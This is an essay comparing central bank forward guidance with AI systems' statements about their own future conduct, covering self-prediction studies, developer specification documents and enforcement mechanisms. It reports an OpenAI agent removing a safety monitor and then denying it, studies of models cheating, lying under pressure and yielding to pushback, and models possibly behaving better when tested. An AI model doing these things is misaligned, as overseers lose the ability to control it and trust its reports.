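Since expected inflation should fall after a gloomy forecast and rise after a promise of easier policy, traders seem to have switched from a mostly Delphic interpretation to a mostly Odyssean one. Andrade and Ferroni then counted how often the presidents used phrases such as "never pre-commit" at press conferences. Each year's average had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the Delphic shocks relative to the Odyssean ones, with Delphic shocks less important when the presidents used the phrases less.

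This fits the idea that wording matters, but the comparison covers only 11 years, 2005 to 2015. Both measures fell towards the end, and any two series that do so tend to be correlated. The sample split isn't decisive either, because it comes a year before the explicit guidance. In the abstract of their 2018 version, Andrade and Ferroni placed the change at roughly the time the guidance began, but that timing still leaves two other possible explanations.

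The lower bound can reduce the share of falls in expected rates that are Delphic, even if the bank's wording and people's understanding of it haven't changed. A gloomy forecast normally lowers expected rates because people expect the central bank to respond with cuts. When rates are already near zero and people expect them to stay there, such a forecast can't lower expected rates as much.

The other is bond purchases. Three of the four large Odyssean shocks described earlier came with news about purchases, which can ease policy without any promise about rates.

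The fourth came in July 2013, with the guidance itself, although any forecaster could have used Draghi's open-ended phrase "extended period of time". Traders may have taken it as a change of policy because the ECB had refused for years to pre-commit. If so, the contrast with the bank's usual statements mattered more than how clear the words were. The FOMC had used almost the same phrase since March 2009, apparently with much less success.

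### Rerunning 2009 to 2014

In the second half of their 2016 paper, Campbell and colleagues asked how the US economy would have performed without the Fed's guidance. They fitted a model to data from 1993 to 2008, then used it to estimate which shocks hit the economy from late 2008 through 2014. They treated guidance as the difference between the interest rates markets expected up to ten quarters ahead and the rates the Fed's pre-crisis rule would have produced.

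They then reran the period with the same non-monetary shocks but a different central bank. This imaginary bank followed the pre-crisis rule as closely as the lower bound allowed, and the public understood it perfectly. The difference between the actual and imaginary economies measures the effect of guidance.

In 2009 and the first half of 2010, the guidance did harm. Markets expected the Fed to raise rates sooner than the old rule implied, and in the model this lowered the output gap's low point from −4 to −6 percent. For the next year, expected rates were close to those the rule implied. They fell below them only after the FOMC named "mid-2013" in August 2011, mostly for rates more than a year ahead. Campbell and colleagues estimate that, from late 2011, guidance sped up the recovery and brought inflation closer to target.

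If the estimates are right, the vague phrases failed because people didn't expect a long period of low rates, not because the prospect of one alarmed them, as Woodford feared. Giving a date corrected this by showing how long to expect low rates, though it made the reason for them no clearer.

The early harm may be overstated. Futures prices reflect an average of possible outcomes, and rates near the lower bound can rise a lot but hardly fall. If traders see an 80 percent chance that the rate will still be zero and a 20 percent chance that it will be 2 percent, the futures rate is 0.4 percent, even though they think the rate will probably stay at zero. This averaging could explain some of the apparent expectation of early tightening.

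Campbell and colleagues also could not tell whether the FOMC had wanted markets to expect higher rates in 2009 and 2010 or had failed to make itself understood. A misunderstanding is plausible because the Fed's staff were assuming even lower rates than the old rule implied.

The model treats all guidance as Odyssean, which is a more serious limitation for judging the dates. If the "mid-2013" statement made people gloomier about the economy, their gloom would enter the model as a separate shock and appear in both versions of history. The estimated benefit of guidance could then be too large, because it would include the effect of lower expected rates but not of any pessimism the statement caused. The model therefore cannot show whether the statement backfired.

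Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, provide some evidence that the dates and thresholds changed what markets believed about the Fed's policy rule, and did not only make them more pessimistic about the economy. They found that market participants had come to expect the FOMC to wait for lower unemployment before raising rates. People could welcome this change in the expected rule without thinking that the Fed had made a promise.

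The committee changed its actions as well as its wording in these years. Soon after naming "mid-2013", it began shifting its holdings towards longer-term bonds, partly, as Evans recalled, to make the date more credible. In September 2012 it combined the "considerable time" wording with new purchases of $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities a month. The share of forecasters whom Andrade and colleagues classed as optimists was highest after that announcement, but those forecasters could have been responding to the purchases as much as to the clearer wording.

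## The opposite mistake: forecasts heard as promises

People can also make the reverse error and treat a central bank's forecast as a commitment. When the economy changes and the bank revises its forecast, they feel it has broken its word, and anyone who relied on the forecast when borrowing may lose money. Policymakers who expect this reaction may stick to an outdated forecast to avoid it.

### The dots

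Since January 2012, the FOMC has regularly published the policy rate that each policymaker thinks will be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. Each projection is an anonymous dot on a chart known as the dot plot. Bernanke warned from the start that the dots were not unconditional pledges.

In June 2026, 18 policymakers submitted dots. Nine expected to raise the rate by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut, PBS reported. The median was 3.8 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). Policymakers normally enter the middle of a quarter-point range, which would be 3.625 percent for no change and 3.875 percent for one rise. Because half the group expected a rise and half did not, the median fell halfway between those two rates, at 3.75, which rounds to 3.8. It therefore probably matched no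 policymaker's own forecast.

A reporter told Warsh that markets had taken the nine dots as forward guidance. Warsh replied that policymakers had submitted the dots "with pencils", the kind with big erasers, and did not feel bound by them even six days later. He added that each dot was a modal forecast, meaning the single outcome its author thought most likely. Suppose a policymaker sees a 40 percent chance of no change, a 35 percent chance of one rise and a 25 percent chance of two. The dot will show no change, even though the policymaker sees a 60 percent chance that the rate will go up.

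In June, the median Fed policymaker projected an interest rate of 3.6 percent at the end of 2027. The economist Robin Brooks reports in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (2026) that by September, after a quarter-point rise, the median policymaker expected one more rise in 2026 and none in 2027. That puts the rate at about 4.1 percent at the end of both years. A firm that took 3.6 percent as a promise and borrowed at a floating rate in June would have found its expected borrowing cost half a point higher three months later. Brooks treats these projections as revisable, and predicted that the figure for 2027 would rise again in December.

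Warsh cites Eric Engstrom's *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (2026) as evidence that surveys and market prices move away from old dots too slowly, which makes their errors predictable. This is consistent with people giving the dots more weight than a forecast deserves, but they may not be hearing a promise. They could be overrating the Fed's forecasting skill or reacting slowly to news of any kind, as traders seem to do with economic data.

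### Published paths in New Zealand, Norway and Sweden

Some central banks publish a single official interest-rate path instead of policymakers' individual views. New Zealand's central bank began doing this in 1997, Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. A single official path might look more like a promise than a set of anonymous views does. But these banks publish a new path several times a year, so people who follow them regularly see the path change.

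The Swedish episode of 2009 described earlier suggests that traders there did not take the Riksbank's path as a promise. They treated it as conditional, and they also disagreed with it. But this is one episode at an unusual time, and professional traders have more practice with such paths than a family choosing a mortgage.

### The Bank of England's threshold

The Bank of England, under its new governor Mark Carney, adopted an unemployment threshold in August 2013. Its policy committee said it intended not to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. The committee listed three conditions that would cancel the guidance: forecast inflation of 2.5 percent or more 18 to 24 months ahead, a rise in longer-term inflation expectations, or a threat to financial stability. Like the FOMC, it said reaching the threshold would not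 automatically lead to a rate rise.

The Bank also forecast that unemployment would take about three years to reach 7 percent. Listeners could combine the threshold with the forecast and conclude that rates would stay low until 2016. The committee had conditionally committed to the threshold, but the date was only a forecast.

Unemployment fell below 7 percent by early 2014, more than two years earlier than the Bank had forecast. In February the committee replaced the threshold with a broader description of the economy's spare capacity and said it expected any rate rises to be gradual. In June Carney warned that the first rise could come sooner than markets expected, but less than two weeks later he sounded more cautious before a parliamentary committee. Pat McFadden, one of its members, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", hot one day and cold the next.

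The Bank kept its commitment not to raise its rate while unemployment was above 7 percent. It did not raise the rate until November 2017, so a family that had borrowed in 2013 expecting low rates until 2016 would have been right. McFadden was complaining about changing signals rather than a broken promise, so his remark is weaker evidence of a misread forecast than its fame suggests. It does show that a central bank can keep its word and still look unreliable if people remember the date more clearly than the condition.

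### What the FOMC removed in June 2026

In December 2014, Kevin Warsh published a review, commissioned by the Bank of England, of its committee's transparency. Twelve years later, as chair of the Federal Reserve, he tried to prevent such misunderstandings by saying less.

The Federal Reserve's April 2026 statement, the last before Warsh took over, contained no date, threshold or promise. It said that "in considering the extent and timing of additional adjustments" to its rate, the committee would assess the data, the outlook and the risks. Three members, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, supported leaving the rate unchanged but voted against the statement because they thought it had an "easing bias". They were probably objecting to the word "additional". The committee's most recent changes had been cuts, so even this vague wording suggested more of them.

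In June the Federal Reserve dropped that sentence and another saying the committee would be prepared to adjust policy if risks emerged. The statement shrank from about 240 words to about 115, and all 12 voting members approved it. The new version gave the decision, described the economy and ended with "The Committee will deliver price stability."

The committee stopped giving guidance about interest rates but made an unqualified promise about inflation. By the tests of departure, temptation and binding, this was a promise to pursue its usual goal, though the committee might later be tempted to break it if lowering inflation meant losing jobs. Because inflation was well above the 2 percent target, people who believed the promise also had reason to expect the committee to raise its rate if inflation did not fall by itself.

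### Why Warsh wanted to say less

Warsh told reporters in June that some members had dropped guidance because it did not suit current conditions, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all. He gave his own reasons in August in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said guidance had been essential in the financial crisis but had "overstayed its welcome".

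His first reason is that policymakers who make "quasi-commitments" about rates limit their freedom to make the right decision when the time comes. This is the problem of a forecast that becomes hard to abandon. Warsh's example was 2021, when he thought guidance might have slowed the Fed's response to high inflation. The FOMC had written in September 2020 that it expected to keep its rate near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on track to exceed 2 percent for some time. It first raised the rate in March 2022. The delay alone does not show that guidance caused it, since policymakers may also have waited because they wrongly expected inflation to fade. That guidance was also closer to a commitment than the dots are.

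Warsh's second reason is what he calls the hall of mirrors. The Fed uses market prices to learn what investors think about the economy, but if investors copy the Fed's forecasts, the prices mostly reflect the Fed's own views. Suppose investors on their own would expect a rate of 4.4 percent, and the Fed publishes a forecast of 3.8 percent. If investors give the two views equal weight, market prices will imply a rate of 4.1 percent. The Fed then sees a disagreement of 0.3 points instead of 0.6, and may miss a warning that its forecast is too low.

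Robert Tetlow, a former senior economist at the Fed, thought this worry was overdone, as Derby and Schneider (2026) report in *Warsh's 'quieter Fed' now includes a smidgen of guidance*. Saying less also removes only some of the Fed's influence on bond prices. Warsh accepted that investors will always try to anticipate the Fed, so prices will still reflect their guesses about its next move. Without guidance those guesses may be less accurate, which makes it harder to tell from bond prices what investors think about the economy.

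### Volatility and borrowing costs

Critics predicted that a quieter Fed would make markets more volatile. In April, before Warsh took office, the Bank of America economist Aditya Bhave told Fortune (2026) that the danger would come when a decision was a close call. The Associated Press' *Warsh's gamble* (2026) added that interest rates could be higher. Lenders who are less sure where the policy rate is going may charge more for long loans, and mortgages would then cost more even if nobody expected a higher policy rate.

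Warsh disagreed. He said in June that markets work best when they react to economic data, and less well when traders keep asking how the Fed will react to it. But interest rate traders have to ask that question. If data show that inflation has risen to 4 percent, a trader must also know what the Fed does at that level to price a futures contract.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) describe the first six weeks without guidance, between the June and July meetings.

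| Measure | Change between the meetings |
|---|---|
| Treasury yields | Up 25 to 30 basis points |
| Expected path of the policy rate | Moderately higher |
| Interest-rate volatility implied by market prices | Largely unchanged |
| Expected share-price volatility (VIX index) | Up modestly, to slightly above its historical median |
| Extra yield on company bonds | Little changed |

Borrowing costs did rise, largely because investors expected a higher policy rate, according to the minutes. Critics had feared a rise for a different reason, but traders did not seem to expect interest rates to become more volatile. Economic data had been solid, and oil prices had risen with the conflict in the Middle East. The staff also thought the Fed's own communications had contributed, because investors found them tougher than expected. With so much other news in those six weeks, we can't isolate the effect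 of dropping guidance.

By late July, market prices fully reflected a quarter-point rate rise by September, but the median respondent to the Fed's survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027. Market prices can include a risk premium, so the real gap in expectations may have been smaller. The committee raised its rate in September, so market prices were the better guide.

Investors had also put the chance of a 25-basis-point rise in July at about one in three. Those odds imply an expected rise of about 8 basis points, so if they still held when the decision came out, leaving the rate unchanged was a surprise of that size. Lunsford found an average surprise of 0.6 basis points from 2003 to 2006, when the committee gave guidance about rates. Comparing one meeting with an average over 23 is weak evidence, but the difference fits Bhave's point about close calls.

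On the day of the July decision, two-year yields fell while ten-year yields rose by 3 basis points and thirty-year yields by 5, according to PCBB's *FOMC* (2026). Yields would move this way if investors expected the Fed to be slower to raise its rate and wanted more compensation for inflation or uncertainty later on. The moves were small, but long-term yields had already been rising, and PBS reported that Warsh had unnerved investors by saying so little about the Fed's next steps.

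### How listeners filled the gap

A month later, at Jackson Hole, Warsh offered the audience an outline of his speech and joked, "just don't call it forward guidance". He then said that policymakers must be confident that underlying inflation is moving to their objective "clearly and at sufficient speed", and that otherwise "we have work to do". Earlier in the speech he had said that inflation was 3.7 percent and that the summer's figures did not show a meaningful improvement in its underlying trend. A listener could conclude from these statements together that he favoured a rate rise.

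Traders did so. Fortune (2026) reported that futures prices after the speech implied a 57 percent chance of a quarter-point rise in September. The journalist Kyle Campbell wrote in *Warsh's words put markets at ease, but volatility remains* (2026) that the relief in long-term bonds did not last. Brooks thought the rise in long-term yields after the July meeting had forced Warsh to sound tough. If Brooks was right, Warsh stayed quiet for about ten weeks until rising yields forced him to speak.

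By the 2012 definitions, the speech was Delphic guidance. It described the economy and how the Fed would respond, without promising a particular decision. Warsh called himself "committed to a discipline, not to a decision". The September rise matched what traders had inferred, so in this case they understood an unlabelled forecast fairly well.

Other policymakers had been discussing their views in public all along. Hammack told Bloomberg that explaining her views was a critical part of the job. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said that if the Fed did not explain how it reacts to the economy, people would "fill in whatever they want it to be". In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says no more market hints as October blackout begins* (2026) reproduced a post by the reporter Nick Timiraos, who counted at least five officials saying in two weeks that there was no urgency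 to act. Warsh, asked about such hints, said, "We're not in that business". On 28 October the committee left its rate unchanged, so the officials' comments had been a good guide to its decision.

The minutes of that meeting show how hard it is to give up guidance. Some policymakers who had wanted a rise said they could accept a pause if investors clearly understood that further rises remained likely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026). On 10 November Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said he was leaning towards a quarter-point rise in December, and that the committee should consider half a point if monthly core inflation came in at about 0.3 percent or more. This was a conditional intention, but it was more specific than anything the FOMC had removed from its statement. Bhave thought that Warsh's reticence might be encouraging his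 colleagues to speak more forcefully. However, officials other than the chair have given more and more public remarks over the past few decades, according to an American Banker analysis described in Kyle Campbell's *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* (2026).

By early December, traders had priced in a quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting, Liezel Once reported in *Fed rate hike all but certain* (2026). Brooks based part of the forecast for that meeting on President Trump's account of a phone call in which Warsh supposedly said the Fed would raise its rate because the economy was in great shape. A second-hand report of a private conversation is a worse source than a committee statement, and it is harder for the committee to correct because doing so would mean commenting on its next decision.

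Listeners who ignore the speeches and study only the Fed's actions may struggle to tell why it set the rate it did. In August 2026 inflation was 3.7 percent and Warsh described the economy as close to full employment. With no output gap, Taylor's formula gives a policy rate of about 6.5 percent, but the actual rate was about 3.6 percent. The Fed might have been holding its rate down because it expected the effects of tariffs and oil prices to fade, because it thought the neutral rate was lower than Taylor's 2 percent, or because it had become more tolerant of inflation. Each explanation implies a different path for rates in 2027. Warsh declined to describe his reaction function in June, and in August he said that economists did not understand the economy well enough to rely on a simple formula. That is a fair reason not to promise to follow one, but it leaves outsiders guessing at the rule.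 If Bauer and Swanson are right that people already often misjudge the rule, saying less about it should lead to more such mistakes. Outsiders may also have fewer decisions to learn from, because Warsh announced in October that the Fed would use some meetings to discuss strategy and make no policy decisions at them (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026).

People can also read meaning into silence. When markets hold a strong view about the next move and the central bank does not contradict it, traders may take this as agreement, as EconReporter's *Warsh Makes the Fed's Reaction Function Unpredictable Again* (2026) pointed out the day after the June meeting. John Williams, by then president of the New York Fed, told Reuters that dropping guidance was right because policymakers lacked the confidence to say where rates were going. If the committee gives guidance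 only when it is confident, traders may instead take its silence as a sign that it is unsure.

Removing guidance protects the Fed from the complaint that it abandoned a published rate path, and may make it easier for committee members to change their minds. But the Fed still publishes the dots, at least until a task force on communications reports, and the public can check its promise to deliver price stability against the inflation figures.

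Warsh has also kept an exception for crises. "I don't believe in forward guidance, absent exigent circumstances, absent a crisis," he said in October. If a central bank gives guidance only in a crisis, giving any reveals that it thinks there is one. If the policy rate falls to the lower bound again and the Fed promises to keep it there into the recovery, people could take the guidance itself as bad news, however it is worded. The harm might be small, since most people would already know that the economy was in trouble. But the public would also have gone years without practice in telling the Fed's forecasts from its promises.

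## What an AI system's statement about its own future conduct amounts to

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a business trip, and the assistant replies, "I will spend no more than $4,000." Its developer has written in a public document that its assistants should keep to agreed budgets, and has a contract with the traveller's employer to refund any overspending. All three statements apply to this trip, but only the contract entitles anyone to a refund if the assistant spends $5,000.

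The committee that issues a central bank's guidance also sets the interest rate. With AI, the speaker and the actor can be different. Developers describe the future conduct of software they control only loosely, and the software writes sentences beginning "I will" that nobody at the company has approved.

### The assistant's own words

A language model generates text, and commands for other software, piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far. Once an assistant has written "I will spend no more than $4,000", that sentence becomes part of the text it works from and can affect what the assistant books next. To that extent, the sentence works like a statement of intention, whether or not a language model can really intend anything.

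This connection can easily break. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT leaves out parts of a conversation that has grown too long, and that users may not know which parts still reach the model. The omitted parts could include the model's earlier statement about what it would do.

OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, and instructions from businesses that build on its models outrank those from users. The assistant's earlier messages have no authority. If an assistant writes "I will not discuss politics today" and the user then asks about an election, the earlier statement does not override the request.

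An agreed budget counts for more, because the user does have authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant proposes a $4,000 limit for a trip to London and asks the user to confirm it. The assistant must then keep to the limit unless the user agrees to change it, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. This is structured like an Odyssean promise, since it rules out something that may look better later. But the assistant's training is the main thing holding it to the limit, and that training may fail.

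### How well models predict themselves

An assistant's statement about its future conduct could still be a good forecast, even if it doesn't bind the assistant. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to predict features of their own responses. The models predicted these features better than other models trained to imitate them, which Binder's team took as evidence that a model has some privileged access to itself.

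Those tests concerned responses to single prompts, but people who rely on an assistant usually want to know how it behaves across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine models from six laboratories, running three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. Their nine sets of tests covered behavior such as cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies.

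One set measured how readily a model gives in to a user. The researchers asked it exam questions in many subjects and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They also asked the model to predict this rate for each subject, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

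The table shows averages over all the tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
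| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself was almost worthless as a forecast. More information improved its predictions, but the improvement did not come from self-knowledge. The model did about as well when asked about AI agents in general, and a different model that read the same record predicted its behavior better than it did. Testing an assistant's competitors would have been a better way to predict where it would give in than asking the assistant itself.

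The word "you" did change the answers about harmful behaviour. Models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, but it sometimes did in the tests. Such an answer is more like a statement of how an assistant *should* behave than a forecast.

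Correlation is a harsh way to score an answer like "I would never do that", because a model that gives the same prediction everywhere scores zero, even if it misbehaves in only 1 percent of cases and its prediction is nearly right. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases where behaviour varied too little to rank, which makes the scoring fairer but leaves the least evidence about the best-behaved models. They concluded that a model's "I would not" should not reassure anyone. That seems right for a model with no track record. When tests show that a model almost never misbehaves, the model's own statement adds little to the reassurance the tests already provide.

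Models may have some self-knowledge. A model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with its conduct after the researchers allowed for how other models behaved. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in 2025 that models could detect some of their own internal activity, and that more capable models did this better. Blandfort and Pawar saw no similar improvement in forecasts of conduct. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the smaller models by only 0.02 when describing themselves, though the margin of error allows for a gain of up to 0.17.

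Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

An assistant can be wrong even about what it has already done. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

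### Stated and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people give when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete scenarios.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between the values models state and the values they favor in dilemmas depends heavily on how researchers ask. The researchers asked 24 models which value in a pair mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which these values conflicted. They ranked the 16 values from each exercise and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

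| Could the model decline to choose? | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Only when comparing values in the abstract | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| In both exercises | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second row is encouraging. Models could answer "equal" or "it depends", and once the researchers dropped those answers, the remaining priorities predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas fairly well. A preference that a model states when it could have given a neutral answer therefore seems more informative than one it states when forced to choose. But every model gave noncommittal answers to at least 48 percent of the abstract comparisons, and some gave hardly any other kind. The low figures in the last row are partly due to how few definite choices were left to rank.

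The figure of 0.7 may also overstate how well the model predicts its own conduct. Mahajan and colleagues did not check whether Llama's stated values predicted its choices any better than another model's stated values would have. The dilemmas were written questions too, so the "revealed" choices were statements about what to do, with no real consequences.

One part of the study comes close to testing whether a model does what it said it would do. The researchers put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions and ran the dilemmas again. A few models then matched their stated values more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, matched them less closely. Reminding a model of its stated values is apparently not a reliable way to get it to follow them.

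### The developers' documents, line by line

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes Anthropic's equivalent document as setting out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. By the companies' own descriptions, both documents mainly state aims, though some individual sentences do not.

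| Sentence | What it does | Who makes a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec | Describes present conduct | Nobody |
| OpenAI: the assistant "must adhere strictly to the agreed scope" | Instructs the model and states an aim | Nobody |
| OpenAI: "We are committed to safeguarding individuals' privacy" | Promises something vague | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: "We will not allow our models to be used for" large-scale manipulation | Promises a result | OpenAI |
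| Anthropic: "we want Claude to be exceptionally helpful" | States an aim | Nobody |
| Anthropic: Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" | Forecasts conduct | Nobody |
| Anthropic: "We will be open" about such departures | Promises disclosure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: the document "is likely to change in important ways" | Forecasts a revision | Nobody |

The OpenAI wording comes from the 2025 version. The admission in the first row reappeared with the 2026 update. The two promises belong to a list of "red-line principles". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged.

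The hardest sentences to classify in the Model Spec are those with "should" and "must", which make up most of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document is "not a claim" that models already behave this way perfectly, and that its writers usually aim between zero and three months ahead of current behaviour. So "the assistant should ask before deleting files" is part description, part short-range forecast and part target, and a reader can't tell from the sentence how much of each it contains.

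Most of the firmer promises in these documents concern the company's own conduct. That makes sense, because a developer controls its model much less tightly than the FOMC controls its interest rate. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models may not follow the Model Spec:

- Training can lag behind a new version.
- Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.
- No training can cover every situation.
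- A model can learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

A developer can therefore promise to train, test and disclose, but it can honestly offer only a forecast of how the model will behave. OpenAI's promise about manipulation goes further than these, because the company can keep it only if its models and monitoring both work.

The most Odyssean passage in the 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. OpenAI describes this section as making "commitments about our intentions" to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A company short of cash would be tempted to break this commitment, and the main reason to trust the document is OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's wording also blurs the line between a commitment and an intention,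 which the company could honestly change.

### Revising the document and retraining the model

The highest rules in the Model Spec have "root" authority, meaning that no user or outside business can override them, though OpenAI can still rewrite them. In the 2025 version, the rule that an assistant should limit the side effects of its actions, such as deleted files or unwanted purchases, was a root rule. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version moved it down to a level that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise many side effects, but it shows that a rule's current root status doesn't guarantee that the rule will last.

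A later FOMC is just as free to abandon an earlier committee's guidance, but it does so at announced meetings, with recorded votes and published dissents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, but outsiders do not see who objected. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that OpenAI will not write a blog post about every update, although the company publishes the versions themselves. A patient reader can compare them, as Mowshowitz did.

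Retraining is harder to follow because the document can stay the same while the model changes, and a new model may stop behaving in a way that users relied on. Traders would notice at once if the FOMC changed its rate without changing its statement. But everyone outside the company, and perhaps everyone inside it, could miss a change in how an assistant handles one request in a thousand.

Neither kind of revision has to be in bad faith. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their current thinking to look "deeply wrong" later, and a developer that had bound itself never to correct its model would be more dangerous than one that had promised nothing. But a developer that is free to correct a mistake is also free to drop an inconvenient promise, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done.

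### What could bind

Reputation works only if outsiders can spot a broken promise, as Calomiris argued of central banks. Broken promises are harder to spot in an assistant's conduct, which is spread over an enormous number of private conversations, than in a policy rate, which is a single public number. Reputation therefore works less well for developers unless something else exposes or penalizes breaches.

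The law can attach consequences to an assistant's words, but they fall on people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund for bereavement travel, even though the chatbot had promised nothing in any meaningful sense. Laws against misleading customers could also apply to a developer's document. A claim would have a stronger basis in "we will not" than in "the assistant should", particularly when the developer has admitted in advance that its models fall short. A member of the public can read the law and the judgments, and can keep a copy of a conversation as evidence, but cannot see what the same assistant told other people.

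A contract can make a more specific promise, such as the refund for overspending on the London trip. The refund does not make the assistant more predictable, but it makes the developer pay for a bad prediction. The promise is also informative, because a developer that knew its assistant was unreliable would hesitate to make it. If the average overspend is $1,000, refunds cost the developer an average of $100 per trip when the assistant exceeds its budget on one trip in ten, but only $1 when it does so on one trip in a thousand. By contrast, "our assistant should respect budgets" is cheap talk, because even the developer of an unreliable assistant could write it at no cost. Customers can check their own contract, including whether the developer may change the terms without their consent, but other people can check it only if somebody publishes it.

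Customers cannot check some promises. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, the instructions it can add to a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. But users may not know that these messages exist, let alone what is in them. An outside auditor with access to system messages, training goals and internal test results could check. The public could read the auditor's report and learn who paid for it and which version of the model it covered, but would have to trust the findings. After the next round of training, the report would describe an older model.

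Outsiders can do some testing. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. These can help find rules that a model often breaks, but they can't establish that it almost never breaks one. If a user tries an assistant 20 times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. The user would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Even then, a model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility that Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out in their experiments.

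A published decision rule makes checking easier if it names a condition that outsiders can observe, as the FOMC's unemployment threshold did. Outsiders can check "the assistant will not spend more than $4,000" more easily than "the assistant will spend sensibly." Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they prefer to cultivate judgment in most cases because rules fail in unforeseen situations. They keep firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would do serious harm or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 update also puts more emphasis on judgment, though Mowshowitz thinks the Model Spec still relies much more on rules than Anthropic's constitution does. Relying on judgment may well produce better conduct, but it gives the public less to check.

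A rule is most binding when something other than the model enforces it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec recommends recording an agreed task in a standard form that lists the maximum cost, the latest time and the permitted tools, so that the surrounding software can enforce the limits. It also requires a timer after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new agreement. If the payment system declines any charge that would take the total past $4,000, the limit holds even if the assistant has predicted its own behaviour badly or no longer has access to its earlier statement. The traveller can confirm this from a bank statement, which would also show any overspending if the developer altered the payment system. Such limits work for money, time and access to files, which software can measure. They are much less useful for a promise to be honest or to avoid flattery, because another program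 or a person would first have to judge the answer.

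## How a public AI's promise could be heard as a warning

A promise can do harm even if the AI system that makes it is certain to keep it. This could happen with a system that runs something the public depends on, if four things are true:

1. The public thinks the system has information about future conditions that other people lack.
2. The system would take the promised action anyway if it expected bad conditions.
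3. The public can see nothing that binds the system to its promise.
4. The public's response changes the outcome.

If the system seems well informed and nothing seems to bind it, people can easily interpret the promised action as its normal response to trouble. They then take precautions, which may cause the trouble they feared.

### A hypothetical winter

Suppose an AI system manages the power grid of a region with one million households. On the coldest evenings of an ordinary winter, the region uses 9,600 megawatts (MW). Its regular power stations can supply 10,000 MW and its emergency plants another 500 MW. Keeping the emergency plants ready is expensive, so the system normally does it all winter only when it forecasts severe cold. This October it forecasts an ordinary winter, but announces, "I will keep emergency reserves available all winter."

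This promise is Odyssean because the system could save money by breaking it in a mild January. But people would also hear the same words before a severe winter.

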